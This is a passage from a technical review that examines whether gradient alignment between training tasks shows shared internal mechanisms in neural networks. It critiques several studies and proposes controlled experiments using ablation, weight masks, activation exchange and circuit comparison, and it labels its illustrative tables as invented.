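*Form Over Content* also examines the data that Xia and colleagues released, 13,533 selected examples for each target and random seed. The pool contains nothing from the three target benchmarks, but each selection over-represents its target's format. Letter answers are 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection as in the pool, written reasoning is 2.4 times as common in the BBH selection, and short answers are 1.9 times as common in the TyDiQA selection.

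These ratios overstate the role of letters, which make up only 0.9% of the pool and therefore about 3% of the MMLU selection. Long answers fall from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection. The published figures imply that yes-or-no and other short answers rise from 28% of the pool to at least two thirds of the selection. For MMLU, the method seems to favour short answers in general more than letters in particular.

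The ratios also depend on a rule-based program that identified the format of each example. Its classifications matched a person's on 27 of 30 examples, but this check may not have covered letter answers, since a random sample of 30 from the pool would usually contain none. The program detected written reasoning in only 6% of the examples in a source dataset devoted to it. Counting that whole dataset as written reasoning lowers the ratio for BBH from 2.4 to 1.7.

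Format and content are still confounded in the pool, so the selections alone can't show which one the gradients reflect, but they are consistent with the result of the controlled experiment. *Form Over Content* cites a similar case, in which selecting data whose gradients matched those of harmful examples picked out lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

Answers in the same format also often share words, but word overlap is unlikely to fully explain gradient alignment. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve ways of scoring how relevant a training example is to a test example, on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Gradient-based scores agreed only weakly with scores based on shared words. They also agreed only weakly with hidden-state similarity, so a high gradient cosine is not a reliable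 sign of similar internal representations. Where different kinds of score did agree, word overlap and quirks of the prompts seemed to contribute.

### Is handling a format a shared mechanism?

Answering in a given format requires its own computation. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to match its answer to one of the options, find the letter attached to that option and output the letter. If the model uses the same components for these steps on history and arithmetic questions, the two tasks do share a mechanism and their gradient alignment would reflect it, but it would be wrong to call that mechanism a shared reasoning skill.

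The alignment doesn't establish even this much, because gradients also agree when both tasks only need more probability on the answer letters. The shared direction can still be useful. *Form Over Content* accepts that training on data in the right format often improves benchmark scores, and disputes only the explanation. If every example in the pool had the same format, LESS should lose much of its advantage if it mainly matches formats, but keep it if it finds reasoning skills.

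### Correlated labels

Zhang and Cheng take almost the opposite view, claiming that gradient alignment reveals a real relationship between tasks if and only if the tasks share training examples. They define overlap as the number of examples with labels for both tasks, divided by the number with a label for either. Their main test compares gradient cosines with the correlations between the tasks' labels, and on molecular data the two often match well.

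Residuals alone can produce such a match. Suppose a network has learned nothing about photographs and predicts the average label every time, so each residual is the average label minus the true one. Suppose also that different photographs have activations of equal length with no overlap, and that the reading directions of any two heads have the same positive cosine $\kappa$. In the last layer of the trunk, only terms that pair a photograph with itself remain, and

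$$\cos(g_S, g_M) = \kappa\,\frac{\sum_p r_S(x_p)\, r_M(x_p)}{\sqrt{\sum_p r_S(x_p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p r_M(x_p)^2}} = \kappa\,\operatorname{corr}(y_S, y_M)$$

Across many pairs of tasks, the gradient cosines would match the label correlations perfectly, even though the network cannot detect a smile or an open mouth. The match would be less exact in real networks, but it doesn't require a shared mechanism. In Zhang and Cheng's data, the cosines after one epoch had a correlation of 0.63 with the final ones, so much of the pattern appeared early in training.

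Two controls can show how much of the alignment comes from labels. The first shuffles the labels among the photographs, keeping each pair of smile and mouth labels together, and then retrains the network. This preserves the correlation between the labels but breaks their relation to the images, so any remaining alignment cannot come from features that detect smiles or open mouths. The second measures the cosine on photographs chosen so that smiling and non-smiling faces have open mouths equally often. This removes the label correlation without altering the images or retraining the network.

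Zhang and Cheng recognise that their main test may be circular, so they also test artificial tasks. They define eight tasks as weighted sums of ten molecular features and treat the cosine between two tasks' weights as their true similarity. The gradient cosines correlated with this similarity at 0.63. However, if the ten features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, tasks with similar weights also have correlated labels, so the artificial tasks have the same problem as the real ones.

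They also grouped twelve toxicity tests by their gradient cosines and compared the groups with known biological pathways. Agreement was fairly good with nine groups (0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poor with five (0.06) or two (0.18). Nine groups put only three to six of the 66 pairs of tests together. The grouping correctly paired tests that target the same receptor, but the labels of such tests are probably correlated too.

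### Do tasks need to share examples?

To find out how much overlap is needed, Zhang and Cheng took a dataset in which every task had labels for every molecule and removed overlap by randomly dividing the molecules between tasks. The table shows how well the gradient cosines then matched the label correlations.

| Overlap (%) | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
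| Correlation | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The paper describes a sharp transition at about 30% overlap, with reliable correlations above 0.65 from 40%. But the correlation at 40% is 0.53, and it exceeds 0.65 only from 50%. The source of the data is also unclear. The text names SIDER, a dataset of drug side effects, and reports 351 pairs of tasks and a correlation of 0.94 at full overlap. The published results cover only 66 pairs, with a correlation of 0.79 at full overlap.

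The formula that they offer as an explanation has no sharp transition. With $\alpha$ for the overlap, it is

$$r(\alpha) = \rho_{\max}\,\frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\alpha\,\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The fit puts the transition at $\alpha = 0.3$, where the formula reaches half its maximum. The formula then gives 21% of the maximum at 10% overlap, 37% at 20%, 50% at 30% and 61% at 40%. The curve is steepest at zero overlap and flattens steadily as overlap increases.

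Part of the measured fall occurs because the label correlations use only the molecules that two tasks share, so they become less accurate as overlap decreases. With the minimum of 20 shared molecules, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.23. Zhang and Cheng estimate that this instability accounts for half of the decline. The direct effect of labels would also contribute, because in the simplified network only examples with both labels add to the cosine. Differences between the tasks' molecules are an unlikely cause, since a random division gives every task a similar set.

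Their proof that separate examples carry no information about task relationships is only a sketch, based on the claim that gradients from separate examples are independent once the weights are fixed. This independence makes the noise in the two gradients unrelated, but the average gradients still depend on the tasks. If we split the smile photographs into two halves, the gradients from the two halves should still agree on average, since both train the network to detect smiles. The within-task baseline relies on this. The cosines near 0.4 in *Form Over Content* also come from benchmarks with different questions. Gradients can therefore align meaningfully without shared examples, and the simplified network shows that sharing examples is not sufficient evidence of a shared mechanism.

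The requirement makes sense when tasks draw their examples from different sources. If the smile labels come from studio portraits and the mouth labels from street photographs, the cosine reflects differences between the pictures as well as between the tasks. Drawing separate examples for both tasks from the same source fixes this, and repeating the measurement with other sources shows how much the source matters.

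The threshold also fits some of the evidence badly. On a dataset of 21 kinases (a type of enzyme that many drugs target), the average overlap was only about 20%, but the gradient cosines still correlated with the label correlations at 0.67. Zhang and Cheng attribute this result to the pairs with high overlap, since overlap ranged from 5% to 60%. They support this with a correlation of 0.92 within one family of kinases, where overlap was about 50%, but that family contributes only six of the 210 pairs. Calculating the correlation separately for pairs with less than 30% overlap would show whether they are right.

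They also measured overlap in standard molecular benchmarks, found a median of 7.8%, and concluded that low overlap explains seven years of inconsistent results in multi-task learning. Low overlap cannot explain the failures on images, because the Taskonomy tasks that Azorin and colleagues studied all use the same images, and the cosine still did not correlate with the gains from joint training.

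### Transfer between toxicity tests

Zhang and Cheng did find a strong link between alignment and transfer. For each of the 66 pairs of toxicity tests, they trained two single-task networks and one joint network, with three seeds each. They defined the benefit of joint training as the joint network's accuracy score minus the average score of the two single-task networks. This benefit correlated with the gradient cosine at 0.71. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, while pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%.

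This is the best evidence so far that gradient alignment can predict transfer, and the experiment's design may explain why it found this when others did not. All twelve tasks have the same yes-or-no format, the same kind of loss and the same molecules. Averaging the benefit over both tasks in a pair also removes any asymmetry between them, which a cosine cannot predict. However, the 66 pairs are not independent, since each task appears in eleven of them, and the result comes from one dataset.

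It also doesn't establish that the gradients provide information beyond what the labels provide. On these tests, the cosines had a correlation of 0.65 with the label correlations, which one can calculate without training a network. If label correlation predicts the benefit equally well, the gradients are unnecessary. The right comparison is the partial correlation between cosine and benefit, controlling for label correlation, which measures how the two are related among task pairs with similar label correlations.

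### The training objective

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, found that alignment between the same broad tasks can differ a hundredfold depending on the training method. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, coding and logic. The cosines between tasks were around 0.1 with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce a teacher's answers, and around 0.001 with reinforcement learning.

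Their explanation starts from how the reinforcement learning algorithm scores answers. The model writes $G$ answers to each question (16 in their experiments), and a reward function scores them. Each answer's advantage $A_k$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages add up to zero. Let $s_k$ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer $k$, and $\bar s$ the average of these gradients over the group. The update is

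$$\frac1G\sum_k A_k s_k = \frac1G\,\bar s\sum_k A_k + \frac1G\sum_k A_k (s_k - \bar s) = \frac1G\sum_k A_k (s_k - \bar s)$$

When the advantages of the answers to a question sum to zero, any gradient component that all the answers share cancels. Suppose two answers to a mathematics question have the gradients $(5, 1, 0)$ and $(5, -1, 0)$, and two answers to a coding question have $(5, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, -1)$. Supervised training on the first answer to each question gives a cosine of $25/26 \approx 0.96$ between the tasks. Reinforcement learning with advantages of 1 and −1, averaged over the two answers, gives the updates $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, whose cosine is 0.

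The algebra is correct, but it may not be the main reason for the difference. If the model samples answers from its own distribution, the expected value of $s_k$ is already zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. Subtracting $\bar s$ then removes mostly sampling noise. A teacher's answers come from another distribution, so their average gradient may not be zero. If this explanation is right, the source of the answers matters more than the advantages. However, the gradients $s_k$ had a length of about 0.1, and subtracting the group's average reduced it to about 0.01, so the gradients did have a large part in common. One cause could be sampling at a reduced temperature, which favours likely answers.

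Zhu and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the inner product between different tasks' gradients. The bounds depend on the gradients' lengths for supervised training and on their variation within a group for reinforcement learning. They don't explain the small cosines, because a cosine divides by the lengths. The comparison also lacks a within-task cosine, so noise could account for some of the difference.

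Answer format may also matter, because all the supervised answers contained long written reasoning from a teacher, which could give the four tasks a common direction whatever their content. The two methods also used different learning rates and different datasets for mathematics and coding. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers to the same questions would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of where the answers came from.

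Supervised training had higher cosines but did not transfer better. Supervised training on science alone lowered accuracy on logic from 31% to 10%, while reinforcement learning on science left it at 31%. The common direction also did not extend to every pair of supervised updates. The updates for mathematics and coding, for example, pointed in opposite directions.

### The encoder

The way a network processes its inputs has a smaller but noticeable effect. Zhang and Cheng trained four encoders on the toxicity tests. Two take the molecule's graph of atoms and bonds, one takes a text description, and one takes a fingerprint, a fixed list of the small substructures the molecule contains. The gradient cosines from the first three correlated at 0.71 to 0.81 with one another, but only at 0.38 to 0.46 with those from the fingerprint encoder.

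The labels and molecules were the same throughout, so label correlations cannot explain this difference. But without repeated runs of each encoder, we can't tell how much of it is random variation. A claim about shared mechanisms should therefore specify the network it applies to, and a broader claim should be supported by results from several encoders.

### A crossed design

We can separate the effects of task, format and inputs by building a dataset for every combination of the three. For example, a language model could judge whether a text expresses approval, describes the past, names a person or contains a number. These four tasks apply to almost any text. We can ask each question in three formats (yes or no, lettered options and JSON) about three sources of text (product reviews, news reports and forum posts). This gives 36 datasets, which form 630 pairs.

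1. For each source, choose equal numbers of texts for all 16 combinations of the four labels, so that no two tasks' labels are correlated.
2. Assign the letters at random, so that A means "yes" half the time.
3. Use different texts in each dataset, and measure the corrected cosine for every pair at the same checkpoint.
4. Repeat the measurement with the labels shuffled among the texts. Alignment that remains comes from the format or the inputs.
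5. Compare matched versions of the same question in different formats, to detect alignment that an average over all pairs would miss.

The following results are invented to show how to read the design.

| What the datasets share | Pairs | Mean corrected cosine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 216 | 0.00 |
| Task only | 72 | 0.02 |
| Format only | 108 | 0.36 |
| Inputs only | 108 | 0.05 |
| Task and format | 36 | 0.48 |
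| Task and inputs | 36 | 0.07 |
| Format and inputs | 54 | 0.41 |

In this example, sharing a task raises the cosine by 0.02 when the formats differ and by 0.12 when they match. Researchers who used one format throughout would find the effect of task content but not that it depends on format. If they compared only pairs with different formats, they would conclude that content hardly matters.

The 630 pairs aren't 630 independent pieces of evidence, because they come from only four tasks. The error bars should therefore reflect how much the result varies between tasks, as those in *Form Over Content* do for its benchmarks. Adding tasks would improve the estimate of the task effect more than adding texts.

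## Testing whether two tasks use the same internal mechanism

If two tasks' gradients still align after we rule out labels, inputs and answer format as the cause, a shared mechanism becomes more plausible. But alignment only shows that training on either task would change the weights in similar ways, which doesn't establish that the network already uses the same computation for both. To test whether both tasks depend on the same components, and whether those components do the same job in each, we have to intervene inside the network and measure how the predictions change.

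### Silencing components

The simplest test is to ablate one component at a time. This table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for three tasks on photographs of faces.

| Component silenced | Smiling | Mouth open | Wearing a hat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 92 | 93 | 95 |
| Lip-curve detector | 65 | 68 | 95 |
| Eye-crease detector | 80 | 93 | 95 |
| Early edge detector | 54 | 55 | 57 |

The smile and mouth tasks both depend on the lip-curve detector. They also depend on the edge detector, but so does the hat task, so we learn little from it about what smiling and an open mouth have in common. An ablation study therefore needs unrelated tasks as controls.

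To summarise the damage in one number, let $d_A(c)$ be the drop in task A's accuracy when we silence component $c$. One possible measure of causal overlap is

$$O(A,B) = \frac{\sum_c \min\big(d_A(c),\, d_B(c)\big)}{\sum_c \max\big(d_A(c),\, d_B(c)\big)}$$

It is 1 if every component matters equally for both tasks, and 0 if no component matters for both. For the smile and mouth tasks, it is $63/77 \approx 0.82$ with the edge detector and $25/39 \approx 0.64$ without it.

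In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo combined ablation with an analysis of what the components do. They trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, on 15 tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments. In one task, the network receives a direction as input, stores it during a delay, then responds in that direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. An extra input specifies which task to perform.

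Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are states that the network stays in as long as its inputs don't change. Tasks that required remembering a direction used a ring of fixed points, with each position on the ring storing one direction. When they gradually changed the task input from one memory task to another, the ring moved smoothly and stayed intact, which suggests that both tasks use the same ring. They call such recurring patterns dynamical motifs. Other pairs of tasks shared no motifs. For example, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different place between a task that required a delayed response in the opposite direction and one that required an immediate response in the same direction.

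Driscoll and colleagues then silenced clusters of units. Silencing one cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. In the two memory tasks, it disrupted the fixed points during the response but not during the stimulus. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than impaired performance on both tasks would be by itself, because the fixed points show what the cluster contributes to each task.

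In the same study, networks whose units could take negative values developed similar motifs, but spread them across many units instead of concentrating them in clusters. Ablating clusters of units in these networks would not isolate a motif.

Ablation can also miss components that have a backup. Suppose two units both detect the curve of the lips, and each head uses whichever output is larger. Silencing either unit alone changes nothing, but silencing both ruins both tasks. Testing every pair of units would reveal this, but a layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs.

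Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Setting a unit's output to zero may give later layers a value they never normally receive, which may itself cause some of the drop in performance. Common alternatives are to replace the output with the unit's average output or its output on another input.

### Learning a mask for each task

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the set of weights that is enough for a task, instead of removing components one by one. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps or removes each weight. They trained the mask so that the network would answer correctly on one task, with a penalty for keeping weights. They then learned a second mask for another task and compared the two.

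The overlap between two tasks' weight masks can be measured in two ways. The first divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one, and the second divides it by the number in the smaller mask. The choice matters when one task needs many more weights than the other. In a network trained to add and multiply numbers, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used every weight that addition used, the first measure could not exceed $1/3.8 \approx 0.26$, while the second would be 1. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers.

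In another experiment, the network had to compute two sums, $a + b$ and $c + d$, each with its own inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues tested whether the two sums used the same weights by removing every weight in one sum's mask. The table shows the resulting accuracies for a feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

| Network | Weights removed | First sum (%) | Second sum (%) |
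|---|---|---:|---:|
| Feedforward | First sum's mask | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward | Second sum's mask | 92 | 21 |
| LSTM | First sum's mask | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM | Second sum's mask | 99 | 2 |

Both networks had largely learned addition twice, although the two tasks applied the same operation to the same range of numbers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where a task's inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Two tasks can therefore be similar without sharing a mechanism, so a cosine that tracks task similarity does not necessarily show whether they share one.

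Masks can mislead because learning one is a kind of training, which may find a solution that the full network does not use. Masks can also make a shared mechanism look separate. If the network has two copies of a lip-curve detector and both tasks use both copies, the smile mask may keep one copy and the mouth mask the other.

### Exchanging activations

Ablation and masks show which components a task needs, but not whether a component does the same job in two tasks. Exchanging activations can test this. For example, we save the lip-curve detector's output on a photograph with curved lips, then substitute it for the detector's output when we run the network on a photograph with straight lips. If both tasks use the detector for the curve, both predictions should change as if the lips were curved.

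The comparison with real inputs matters when a unit responds to two features, like the unit for A and D described earlier. For example, a network might have three units that output $A + D$, $D$ and $A$. Task 1 computes A by subtracting the second unit from the first, and Task 2 computes D by subtracting the third unit from the first. Ablating the first unit damages both tasks, so the unit looks like a shared mechanism.

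Replacing the first unit's output with its output from an input where A is larger by 1 raises both predictions by 1. If the input itself had the larger A, only task 1's prediction would rise, because the third unit would cancel the change in task 2. The replacement therefore shows that task 2 does not use the first unit to detect A.

In language models, different tasks usually come as different prompts, so we can exchange activations between tasks. Suppose a component signals that the answer is the second item in a list. If we save its output during task A and insert it during task B, the model should answer with the second item in task B's list.

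A successful exchange shows that a component passes on the same information in both tasks, but the network may have computed that information differently in each. An exchange can also fail when the tasks share information but encode it differently, for example with opposite signs. Some methods first learn a translation between the two encodings, but a very flexible translation could find a match that the network never uses.

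### Comparing circuits

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is sufficient for a behaviour. In language models, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. To test a circuit, researchers keep its activations and corrupt the rest of the network, usually with activations from a different prompt. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, define a circuit's faithfulness as the share of the lost performance that it restores:

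$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the performance of the full model, $m(\emptyset)$ is its performance with everything corrupted, and $m(C)$ is its performance with only the circuit intact. If these are 90%, 30% and 84%, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave someone a ring, and must name Matthew as the recipient. In the second, it reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them.

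They found the important attention heads by swapping one head's output at a time between similar prompts and measuring the effect along a single route through the network. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word appears twice, and others, called mover heads, copy the answer from the prompt. In the name task, three heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name. In the colour task, three different heads send the mover heads information about which object to look for. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) belonged to both.

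GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads, so two random sets of this size would share only about two heads. But this baseline is too lenient, as random directions are for the cosine, because some heads may matter for almost any task.

An intervention gives better evidence that the shared heads do the same job in both tasks. The three inhibition heads from the name task were active in the colour task but did not help it. Merullo and colleagues intervened on these heads and on one head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. They forced all four to attend to the wrong colours, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The rise is not surprising, because the intervention itself specified which colours were wrong. The more important result is that the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name task's circuit.

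### Overlap with and without a shared function

More recent studies show that two tasks' circuits can overlap in components that aren't specific to those tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two methods to find circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five language models. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, they compared the effect on a task of ablating its own circuit and ablating another task's circuit. Ablating its own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more for circuits found with one method, and by 5.4 points more for those found with the other. In one model, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, and one of those heads attended mainly to the start of the text.

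Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But they varied greatly between examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

The method for finding circuits also had a large effect. When the components were whole heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). With the first method, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Li and Subramani argue that shared components need not mean a shared algorithm, because every task may need those components.

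Circuits can also differ in structure while doing the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one task, continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. The inputs differed only in how common the tokens were. In the largest model, the overlap between circuits from inputs with similar token frequencies was 0.385, hardly more than the 0.366 for circuits from inputs with different frequencies.

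When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found at only one frequency level to those found at every level, performance at the other levels improved 81% to 97% as much as at the original level. Exchanging activations between inputs of different frequencies also indicated that the model used the activations in the same way. The researchers suggest that the network has redundant routes and that the search picks different ones each time. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small networks to follow two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from memory. Ablation had already shown that the rules used different components, and the tests found differences in both structure and function.

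Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points under a looser test, which keeps every connection leaving a circuit's components instead of only the selected ones. A circuit can therefore seem sufficient when much of the computation happens outside it.

Structural differences between circuits sometimes matter. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of the same task had average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. For some pairs of variants, swapping the circuits clearly reduced faithfulness on both variants' inputs.

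Comparing circuits therefore requires a within-task baseline, just as comparing gradients does. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides one for tasks in which a language model rates answers. In Gemma-3-12B, every pair of rating tasks shared about half or more of their circuit components. Circuits from two halves of the same task's data overlapped at least as much, so sampling noise does not explain the components that the tasks shared. Comparing circuits from unrelated tasks would provide a second baseline, measuring the overlap due to components that every task needs.

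### When alignment and sharing disagree

Two tasks can have aligned gradients with or without a shared mechanism, and the same is true of tasks whose gradients do not align.

| | Shared mechanism | No shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned gradients | Both tasks use one lip-curve detector, and both need it to be more sensitive | Each task has its own detector, but both tasks' predictions are slightly too low |
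| Gradients not aligned | Both tasks use one unit, but their errors call for different changes to it | Each task has its own detector, and its errors call for changes only to that detector |

A single ReLU unit is enough to show a shared mechanism without alignment. Let its incoming weights be $(1, 1)$, and let both heads multiply its output by 10. On the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ the unit outputs 1, so both tasks predict 10 each time. If task A's targets are 9 and 9, and task B's are 9 and 11, the residuals are $(1, 1)$ for A and $(1, -1)$ for B. Averaged over the two inputs, the gradients for the unit's incoming weights are

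$$g_A = \tfrac12\big[10\,(1,0) + 10\,(0,1)\big] = (5, 5), \qquad g_B = \tfrac12\big[10\,(1,0) - 10\,(0,1)\big] = (5, -5)$$

The cosine between the two tasks' gradients is 0, but ablating the unit reduces every prediction to 0 and raises the average squared loss from 0.5 to 40.5 for task A and to 50.5 for task B. Both tasks depend entirely on this unit, and it performs the same function in each. As we saw earlier, solved tasks can also share a mechanism without having aligned gradients.

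For alignment without a shared mechanism, let a trunk have three weights, $w_A = 1$, $w_B = 1$ and $w_0 = 0$, and let the predictions be

$$f_A = w_A x_A + w_0, \qquad f_B = w_B x_B + w_0$$

Suppose $x_A$ and $x_B$ are each 1 or −1, all four combinations occur equally often, and every prediction is 0.1 too low. The gradients for $w_A$ and $w_B$ average to zero because the positive and negative inputs cancel. Only $w_0$ has a nonzero average gradient, −0.1 for both tasks, so the cosine between the two tasks' gradients is exactly 1. But removing $w_A x_A$ ruins performance on task A and doesn't affect task B, and removing $w_B x_B$ does the reverse. Removing $w_0$ changes nothing, because it is still zero.

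The next training step would raise $w_0$ and give both tasks a small shared component. The gradients show which additions would help both tasks, while ablation shows which components the tasks already use. Alignment caused by answer format may arise in a similar way.

### The case for alignment as evidence

Gradient alignment can still be evidence that two tasks share a mechanism. The inner product of two task gradients is a sum over the trunk's weights, so it must be zero if the tasks use entirely separate weights. A cosine reliably different from zero therefore proves that at least one weight affects both losses. This conclusion is weak because most weights in a typical trunk affect both losses a little, but strong alignment might indicate substantial sharing.

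Zheng and colleagues propose a stronger hypothesis about solutions to the same mathematics problem. If two correct solutions use the same reasoning, their gradients should have a cosine close to 1, because a gradient step on either one changes the same circuits. The gradients of solutions that use different reasoning should align only weakly, because steps on them change different parts of the network.

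The test used six problems that can each be solved in at least two well-known ways. For each problem, correct solutions were collected from a model during training, sorted by method and compared with an expert's solution. The table gives the average GAR scores.

| Problem | Expert's method | Same method | Other method | Different method |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Equilateral triangle | Complex numbers | 0.52 | Distance formula | 0.11 |
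| Number bases | Modular arithmetic | 0.41 | Exhaustive search | 0.09 |
| Integer square roots | Completing the square | 0.46 | Substitution | 0.14 |
| Surface area of a cube | Cross product | 0.38 | Coordinate geometry | 0.12 |
| Numbers with four different digits | Listing cases | 0.43 | Inclusion–exclusion | 0.16 |
| Chairs in a circle | Recurrence | 0.48 | Burnside's lemma or complement | 0.13 |
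| Average | | 0.45 | | 0.13 |

The difference is large and has the same direction in all six problems. If each direction were equally likely, all six would agree only one time in 32. This is the most direct evidence so far that alignment can distinguish between different ways of solving the same problem, not just between different problems.

The result is still far from showing shared mechanisms. The GAR score omits the trunk's gradient, and the experiment compares two answers to one problem, not two tasks. Solutions that used the same method scored higher, but their average of 0.45 is well below the value near 1 that the hypothesis predicts for full gradients.

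Wording is the most obvious alternative explanation. A solution that uses complex numbers has different symbols and intermediate results from one that uses the distance formula. Zheng and colleagues argue that surface features such as length and phrasing affect only the overlap between hidden states, not between residuals. But the residuals depend on which token comes next, so changing the wording changes them directly. The solutions also came from a model trained with a reward for similarity to the expert's solution, so the model may have copied the expert's phrasing in solutions that use the same method.

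Rewriting the expert's solution in another language or notation would help separate wording from method. If the score mainly measures method, the rewritten solution should still score much higher than one that uses a different method in the original notation. A causal test would then check whether ablating the same heads makes both same-method solutions less likely, and whether different heads matter for the other method.

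Solutions that look alike may come from different computations. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from a language model and estimated how strongly each internal feature pushed the model towards each answer. Answers with similar meanings often had different patterns of influence, and answers with different meanings sometimes had similar ones. These influences were estimated by multiplying activations by gradients, not measured by removing the features.

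### An experiment with known sharing

Testing how well gradient alignment indicates a shared mechanism requires measuring both the cosine similarity between task gradients and the tasks' causal overlap in the same network. A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found no study that does this.

*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) comes closest to testing whether gradient alignment tracks shared components. It trained a network on one task and then on a second, which varied from identical to the first to having opposite targets for the same inputs. As the targets moved apart, the gradients went from aligned to opposed, and the network forgot more of the first task. The paper calls gradient overlap "a local diagnostic of task conflict". It compares the cosine similarity between the tasks' gradients with forgetting, but not with the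 components each task needs.

A better test would use a network in which researchers control how much the tasks share. Suppose a trunk has eight separate modules, each computing one feature of the input with its own weights. Each task predicts the sum of four modules' outputs, and two tasks have $k$ modules in common, where $k$ runs from 0 to 4. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the two tasks' lists of residuals over a batch. If all modules have output gradients of equal length, and the gradients for different inputs do not overlap, then

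$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \rho\,\frac{k}{4}$$

A cosine of 0.25 could mean that the tasks share one module and make identical errors, or that they share all four and make only weakly related errors. If $\rho$ is negative, tasks that share every module will appear to conflict. The experiment should therefore vary sharing and residuals separately:

1. Build pairs of tasks for each value of $k$, and ablate each module to confirm that the tasks depend on the intended ones.
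2. For each value of $k$, choose targets that make $\rho$ equal to −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.
3. Add pairs that depend on the same module for different features. Ablation should show overlap in these pairs, but exchanging activations should show that the module's job differs.
4. Rescale the ReLU units without changing any predictions, and vary the answer format and the stage of training.
5. Measure the cosines and within-task baselines, and ask someone who does not know $k$ to estimate it from them.

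If the estimates are accurate only when $\rho$ is fixed, researchers cannot use an ordinary cosine to measure how much computation two tasks share. They could then try giving both tasks the same artificial residuals, which sets $\rho$ to 1. In the simplified network, the cosine would equal the fraction of modules the two tasks share. In other networks, the cosine's sign would depend on which answer counts as "yes", and rescaling could still change its size.

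A more realistic test would use networks that learn what to share. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* includes a 15-task problem like the one Driscoll and colleagues studied. One could compare the cosine with the causal overlap $O(A,B)$ for each of the 105 task pairs, and repeat this for several networks. As with the toxicity tests, the comparison should control for correlations between the tasks' targets.

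Driscoll and colleagues found that their two categorisation tasks shared fixed points during the stimulus period, while the delayed opposite response and immediate response tasks did not. If the gradient cosine measures shared mechanisms, it should be clearly higher for the categorisation pair during that period, even when the residuals are equally correlated in both pairs.
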